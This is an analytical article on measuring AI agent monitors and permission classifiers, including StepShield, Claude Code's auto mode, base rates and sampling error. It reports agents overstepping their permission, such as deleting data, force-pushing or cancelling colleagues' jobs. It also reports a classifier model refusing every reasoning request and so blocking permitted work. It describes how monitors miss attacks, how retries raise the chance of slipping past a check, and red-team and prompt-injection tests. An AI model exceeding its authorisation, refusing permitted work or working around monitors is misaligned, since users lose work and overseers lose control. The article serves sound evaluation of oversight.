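*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that go "rogue", meaning they do something harmful without authorisation from their task, such as copying secrets or deleting data. Language models wrote 9,429 runs based on 127 incident patterns, and each rogue run has a label marking its first rogue step. The main results come from 216 runs whose patterns were not used to develop the monitors. Half were rogue, and the other half completed the same tasks properly. The monitors saw one proposed action at a time and could not look ahead.

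The study's new measure is the early intervention rate. Among the rogue runs that a monitor flagged, it is the share in which the first alert came at the first rogue step or within the next three. An alert before the first rogue step earns no credit, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet. (In the Agent-Sentry test described earlier, such a block counted as a success.)

The last two columns below show the precision that the formula gives for the measured rates, first at the study's base rate and then at 0.1%.

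| Monitor | Block rate | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Pattern matcher with 847 rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Pattern matcher, then language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 23 types of behavioural constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 8% | 0.1% |

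The pattern matcher has a block rate of 86%, but its alerts are almost uninformative. At a base rate of 8.1%, 9% of them would be correct, compared with 8.1% if runs were flagged at random. Their timing was also no better than chance, where an alert at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 24%. On average, the first alert came five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

The early intervention rate leaves out the runs a monitor missed, so a monitor that rarely fires could still score well. Multiplying this rate by the block rate gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, which is 85% for the language model and 20% for the pattern matcher.

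The language model's 60% precision is less reliable than it looks. Felicia and colleagues also ran the monitors on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where the language model caught only 62% of the rogue runs and flagged 36.4% of the clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, those rates would give it a precision of 13%. The pattern matcher flagged 18.6% of the clean runs in the larger set, so the order of the two monitors' false positive rates reversed. The researchers explain that this set used the same templates they had used to develop the detection patterns, which made its clean runs too easy for the pattern matcher and too hard for the language model. Their explanation is more convincing for the pattern matcher than for the language model.

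### Is 8.1% realistic?

The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs that Felicia and colleagues put into their largest test set (639 of 7,935). They call it conservative because other studies report higher failure rates, such as 23.9% in ToolEmu and at least 62.5% in AgentHarm. But those tests were designed to provoke failures, so they are poor evidence about ordinary use. Felicia and colleagues also write that real rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one run in twelve.

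The little evidence from real use suggests a much lower rate. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its employees' coding runs over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 runs raised a moderate-severity alert, many because of deliberate testing, and none raised an alert of the highest severity. That is fewer than one run in 10,000. This rate excludes minor incidents and anything the monitor missed, and it comes from employees, few of whom are attackers.

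In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's coding agent Codex is supervised. Most of its actions stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and need no approval. A second agent reviews the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary and approves about 99% of them. Even if every refusal were correct, the reviewer would be catching violations in only about 1% of the actions it sees. If the base rate among those actions were 8.1%, it would be missing about seven of every eight violations.

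Hidden instructions on the web are rarer still. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. Their keyword search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and agents don't visit pages at random, so agents may encounter injections at a different rate. But an injection doesn't always lead to a violation. Many were attempts by site owners to deter or detect bots, and in the researchers' trials even the most susceptible models obeyed at most 8% of the time.

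The search is an example of the base-rate problem. It wrongly flagged only about 9 pages per million, but slightly more than half of the 20,350 pages it matched were harmless. Google had the same difficulty in its own scan of the web, where many matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection.

A base rate of 0.1% is therefore not too low for ordinary use, and may be too high. At that rate, StepShield's best-balanced monitor would raise about 59 false alerts for each correct one. Since nobody knows the true base rate of a new product, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful actions, already reports precision at a stated base rate.

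### From rates to daily counts

Precision describes the alarms but not how many there will be. For that, the rates have to be multiplied by the volume of activity:

- Expected misses = actions × base rate × miss rate
- Expected false blocks = actions × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day behind the hypothetical guardrail described earlier, which has a 95% block rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

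| Base rate | Violations per day | Misses per day | False blocks per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 495 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.5 | 500 | 2% |

The number of false blocks hardly depends on the base rate, so the company can predict it without knowing how often anyone attacks. If a person spends two minutes on each, 500 false blocks a day take nearly 17 hours. The number of misses is proportional to the base rate, so it is much harder to predict. Even the 0.5 misses a day in the last row add up to about 180 a year. Whether preventing violations justifies the false blocks depends on the cost of each, as in the cost rule above.

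*Evaluating Deception* suggests raising the effective base rate by checking only the riskiest actions, which the company could do. Suppose all 100 violations in the middle row fall among 5,000 risky actions, such as payments and deletions. Checking only those gives about 25 false blocks a day and a precision of 79%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because harmless actions that look risky tend to trigger more false positives. If the false-positive rate on them were 2%, precision would be 49%.

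These false blocks may interrupt fewer runs than the formula for independent blocks predicts. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor with a nominal flag rate of 5% per call would have flagged about 69% of runs if the flags had been independent. Because they clustered, it flagged 59%.

### Why attackers make the base rate unstable

Attackers can choose when to attack, whom to attack and how often to try, so attacks may become more common when a defence is weak. The same formula applies to screening tests in medicine, but a disease doesn't become more common because a test is weak.

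Suppose the company normally sees 10 attempted violations a day, as in the last row of the table, and one day an attacker makes 5,000 more. The base rate rises from 0.01% to nearly 5%, and precision rises from 2% to 90%. The guardrail looks far better, but misses rise from one every two days to about 250 in a single day. An estimate based on the previous month, though accurate for that month, would have been useless for planning for the attack.

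This calculation assumes that the block rate stays at 95%, which is optimistic because an attacker may switch to a method that the guardrail misses. Violations then rise while the number of blocks stays the same, so a steady number of blocks is weak evidence that the number of attacks is steady.

A base rate measured on the web has a similar weakness, because a few people can change it. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found were on 285 hosts, and one host had the same wording on 548 pages. Rates also change over time. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

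It is safer to plan separately for a quiet period with hardly any attacks and for a determined attack with a stated number of attempts. Averaging the two gives a base rate that may never occur.

### Sampling error

The block rate and false-positive rate are themselves estimates from a limited number of cases. If a guardrail blocks 54 of 60 violations, its measured block rate is 90%, but another 60 violations of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. For a measured rate *p* from *n* independent cases, a rough 95% margin of error is:

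Margin ≈ 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the margin is about 8 percentage points. The rough formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is better, and gives 80% to 95%. With ten times as many cases (540 of 600), the interval would be 87% to 92%, only about a third as wide, because the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

Small errors in a low false-positive rate have a large effect on precision. StepShield's 5.6% false-positive rate is based on 6 of 108 clean runs, with a Wilson interval of 2.6% to 11.6%. Across that interval, at a base rate of 8.1%, the language model's precision could be anywhere from 42% to 77%, even if its block rate were known exactly.

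A result of zero needs an interval too. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. A guardrail that wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless actions may therefore still have a false-positive rate as high as 1%. For a company whose agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 false blocks a day.

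*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers on it could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.57%. A perfect score is good evidence against a true rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would get one only 0.5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get one 59% of the time, and ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 prompts.

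Some permission systems rely on much smaller samples. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises letting an agent act alone after ten approved actions in a row. Ten successes don't rule out a failure rate of one in four. The record may also reflect the approver's care more than the agent's reliability.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

The formulas above assume independent trials. Running the same scenario 50 times does not give 50 independent trials, because whatever makes the scenario easy or hard is the same every time. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, for example, all the successful attacks were in the same scenario, out of 14 tested.

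Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If each scenario has *m* runs, and the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario is *ρ*, then:

Effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

A hypothetical test has 20 scenarios with 50 runs of each, or 1,000 runs in all. These count as 1,000 independent trials if *ρ* is 0, but only about 64 if *ρ* is 0.3. If all runs of the same scenario end the same way, *ρ* is 1 and the 1,000 runs count as only 20 trials.

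If no attack succeeds in any of the 1,000 runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3%. This limit is fair for further runs of the same 20 scenarios. But the tester has seen only 20 scenarios, so up to about 14% of new, similar ones could be breakable. Narrowing that limit would take more scenarios rather than more runs of the same ones.

The same problem is worse with adaptive attacks. If an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, Kaur would count them all as one trial. A second trial would need another person, or at least a fresh start.

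Published results often lack the information needed to correct them. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

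### Comparing two systems on the same cases

If two guardrails have faced the same cases, comparing their separate intervals to decide which is better wastes information. Cases that both block or both miss don't show which is better, so only the cases on which they differ should count.

Suppose that guardrail A blocks 450 of 500 violations (90%) and guardrail B blocks 465 (93%). Treated as two separate samples, the difference of 3 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The results case by case are more informative:

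| | B blocks | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 440 | 10 |
| A misses | 25 | 25 |

The guardrails differ on 35 violations, of which B alone blocked 25 and A alone blocked 10. If they were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, is about 1.7%, which is fairly strong evidence that B has the higher block rate. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

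The totals alone would not have been enough to compare A and B, because they don't show how many violations both missed. If A and B had never missed the same violation, the block rates would still be 90% and 93%, but B alone would have blocked 50 violations and A alone 35. If the two were equally likely to block a violation, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 13%. Researchers who publish the result of every case let others make this comparison.

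Abbasi and colleagues compared two detectors by the area under the ROC curve. One scored 0.879 and the other 0.856, and their separate intervals overlapped. When the researchers compared the two on the same resampled runs, the interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.043, which just excludes zero.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If 20 of the 25 violations that only B blocked are runs of one scenario, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. B may also simply be stricter than A, so the tester should repeat the comparison on the harmless cases, counting those that only A or only B blocked.

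## One system measured several ways: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic published the first measurements of the classifier in March 2026 and made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August. The classifier's published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the cases tested, although the classifier and the agent also changed during the year.

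### How the check works

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, an action takes one of three routes:

1. **No check, because nothing changes.** The agent may read and search files freely. Actions that match a rule the user wrote earlier also run, unless the rule is broad enough to permit almost any code.
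2. **No check, because the user can review the change later.** This covers edits to files inside the project directory, where version control keeps the old versions.
3. **The classifier.** Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and everything else go here.

The classifier is a language model. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. An action that passes the filter runs immediately. If the filter flags an action, the model gets the same input again and reasons about it before making the final decision. The reasoning stage can therefore allow an action that the filter flagged, but it can't stop one that the filter let through.

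The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool outputs, which might contain injected instructions. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier still can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

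When the separate probe for injections finds something suspicious in a tool output, it adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the output through.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In March, the software ended unattended runs at that point, since they have no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working in such runs, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

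This change matters if an agent keeps trying for the same forbidden result. Suppose each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds would then be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are probably less independent than that, since the classifier is likely to judge similar commands similarly. A limit on consecutive blocks helps most when nobody is watching the agent.

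### The first published rates

In March, Anthropic reported false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It also reported misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
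| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false positives but more than doubles the misses. The rule from the section on trade-offs can help choose between using the filter alone and adding the reasoning stage. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a violation. In 10,000 actions, the filter alone would prevent about one more violation than the two stages together (10 × 10.4%) and cause about 809 more false blocks (9,990 × 8.1%). The filter alone is therefore better only if a miss is worse than about 780 false blocks.

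For leaks, the reasoning stage adds only 3.9 points to the miss rate, so it would do more harm than good only if a miss were more harmful than about 2,100 false blocks. An accidental leak of a company's passwords might well be that harmful, but few deletions of an old code branch would be.

The calculation treats rates from different datasets as if they described the same activity. The false positives come from ordinary work at one company, while the 52 overeager actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The 52 exclude violations that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

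The sample of 52 cases is also very small. The 17% presumably means 9 misses, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases, so it is probably an average over several runs. The difference between the two rates is about five actions. If the reasoning stage had released three more violations than the filter did, the break-even point would have been about 1,400 false blocks per extra violation. If it had released eight more, the break-even point would have been about 530.

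In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change made its performance worse overall.

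If 0.1% of actions should be blocked, about one block in six would be correct with both stages, compared with one in 90 for the filter alone. This low precision is easier to tolerate because a false block usually makes the agent retry once and doesn't end the task.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, provides a little evidence about blocks outside Anthropic. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, and cites this as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". But nobody reported how many of the blocks were correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, about 10% of sessions with only 26 calls to the classifier, all harmless, would include at least one block.

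### When the request is ambiguous

The misses Anthropic described involve doubtful permission, and a benchmark published in April tests only such cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers when some of the matching jobs belong to a colleague. The label depends on whether every item the agent changes has the right ticket, owner and environment.

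The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the forbidden actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so on these cases it did no better than random blocking. It was stricter when the request concerned a production system instead of a development one, which reduced misses over all 253 actions from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised false positives from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier evidently responded to how risky an action looked and barely distinguished whose job or file it affected.

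Auto mode also made little difference to how many tasks Claude Code completed safely. With the same model, it completed 32.8% safely in auto mode and 29.7% with all checks off, a difference of four tasks.

The 81% is for the whole product, including its exemption for file edits. In many cases, the agent couldn't find the command it needed and instead edited a project file that held the list of jobs or stored objects. These edits caused 49 of the 78 misses in the storage tasks. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since editing a local list would not usually delete anything from a real storage service. But some real projects keep the configuration of live systems in project files, and the exemption could let a harmful edit to those files through.

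Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent went too far during ordinary work. The benchmark deliberately makes permission unclear and places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Because it stress-tests one weakness, its rates don't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use.

The benchmark's labels also differ from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name, the classifier should block the action, even if the agent picked the right job. Some of the benchmark's false positives would therefore be correct blocks under Anthropic's policy, though most of its misses would still count as misses.

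### Writing the permission down

In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the failure came from the unstated rules. They ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%).

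With only 24 cases, the interval around this rate runs from about 35% to 72%, which is too wide to show an improvement on April's 70.3%. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions to the classifier again, it missed 10 in one repetition and 16 in another. The agent, now running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed more clearly: it sent 24 forbidden actions to the classifier, compared with 91 in April.

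Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the classifiers judge the recorded actions again. For Claude Code, this gave:

| Request | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
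|---|---|---|
| As originally written | 67% | 42% |
| With the permitted scope stated | 8% | 2% |

Both errors fell sharply with the same classifier and the same actions, which no change of threshold could achieve. But the sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. A real user may forget a restriction or not know that it matters.

Stating the scope helped the agent even more than it helped the classifier. When Claude Code repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentences, it attempted no forbidden actions, and the share of tasks ending in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94%.

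Using a stronger model as the classifier was much less successful. With Claude Opus 5.5 in that role, misses on the original requests fell from 10 to 1 of the 24. But Opus 5.5 refused to answer all 197 times the software asked it to reason about an action, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from a separate set of tasks. Judged by the miss rate alone, this malfunction would have looked like a large improvement.

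### Harm that the command does not show

Clear permission doesn't help if the classifier can't tell what a command will do. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only what it should.

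With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked the command in 3.9% of their harmless counterparts. The 62.7% measures harmful outcomes, so it also depends on how often the agent ran the tool. Without any approval step, the same agent model caused harm in 71.6% of the tasks, but that test used different software.

The researchers replaced the built-in check with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows an approving model what changed. This let the model tell the twins apart. With the same agent and approving model as before, the harm rate fell to 6.9% and the false-block rate to 2.0%.

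The test used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so its results aren't for the product that Anthropic ships. A Claude model might have done better in either role. The researchers were also promoting a competing design. But whichever model is used, a classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish a harmful tool from its harmless twin unless the agent has shown the tool's code in an earlier call.

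Auto mode also depends on the user being trustworthy. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several agent defences, placed an instruction to make a certain call in the agent's system prompt and recorded whether each defence allowed the call. When the testers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This fits its purpose, which is to check that actions match the user's wishes, so its miss rates are weak evidence of how it handles direct attacks. However, according to Anthropic's August announcement, the classifier should never approve data leaks, even on request. The main results in *Ajar* cover only calls that the agent agreed to make, since the others never reached the classifier.

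### Compared with human approval

The practical alternative to auto mode is often a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

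The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the paired table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

A split of 800 to 6 can't be chance. The testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

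Nobody measured how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison has no false-positive rate for either. The 0.4% from March can't be used instead, because it comes from an earlier version and different work. Anthropic also doesn't say how many distinct dangerous commands there were. If the study repeated a small set of them across the 1,053 sessions, the 89% is a much less certain estimate for new commands than the large sample suggests.

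The testers may not have behaved like ordinary users either. They could have been careless because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of their own, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, is convinced that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

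Anthropic also notes that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. By itself, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse them.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those sessions, the fair comparison is with no approval at all, so even a moderate block rate would make auto mode an improvement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

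That recommendation complicates another of its comparisons. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But careful users may switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as one of the Gusto engineers Vorwerck interviewed does. Manual sessions could then contain more harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

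### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode against attacks. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would stop them. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested the classifier on those attacks and on others it had kept secret. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

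The secret attacks are the better test, since Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the secret attacks too, the new one missed nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, at least those by the same attackers.

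Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks or how false positives changed. A stricter threshold could have produced the same fall in misses, although extra information can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7% also isn't an attack success rate, because Apollo placed the harmful actions in the records and the agent had no chance to resist.

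The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested the agent and the check together. It wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials and the limit is about 4%. The appropriate limit is probably between the two. The 4% figure is more relevant to how the agent would handle new kinds of injection.

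The test provides almost no evidence about the check itself, because attacks on the models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off. That figure fits 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the 720 is probably the number of attempts per model. Even if auto mode had no effect, 2,160 attempts at that rate would produce no successes about 14% of the time.

The effect of a check is easier to measure with a more vulnerable agent. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. The reviewer, or the restrictions that come with it, removed about 69% of the successes. Auto mode had the better final result, but these figures don't show which check is better. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

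Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a transfer test. Neither upper limit applies to an adaptive attacker, who studies auto mode and designs an attack for it. Willison asked for more independent confirmation when the results came out. Later in August, an outside researcher reported a targeted attack on auto mode and claimed an 80% success rate, according to Willison (2026).

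### What each miss rate measures

The rows below cover auto mode as Anthropic shipped it at the time of each test. The last row gives an attack success rate because Trajectory Labs did not count how many forbidden actions reached the check.

| Miss rate | Cases | Unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 52 real overeager actions, March | Action | How often does the check miss the kind of excess that people noticed in ordinary work? |
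| 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic data leaks, March | Attempted leak | How often does it miss an attempt to send data out? |
| 81.0% | 142 forbidden actions after ambiguous requests, April | Action | How often does the whole product let the agent exceed permission that the user left unclear? |
| 70.3% | The 91 of those actions that the classifier reviewed | Action | How often does the classifier itself fail in such cases? |
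| 54% | 24 forbidden actions after the same requests, November | Action | How often does a newer classifier fail, with a newer agent? |
| 8% | The same 24 actions, with the permitted scope stated | Action | How often does it fail when it has the rule? |
| 11% | 1,053 planted dangerous commands, August | Command, one per session | How often does it approve an obviously dangerous command? |
| 7% | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, August | Attack inserted into a recorded session | How often does it miss malicious actions, some of which Anthropic had used to improve it? |
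| 0% (attack success) | 72 injection scenarios, ten runs each, August | Attempt | How often do attacks written for an older model get past the agent and the check together? |
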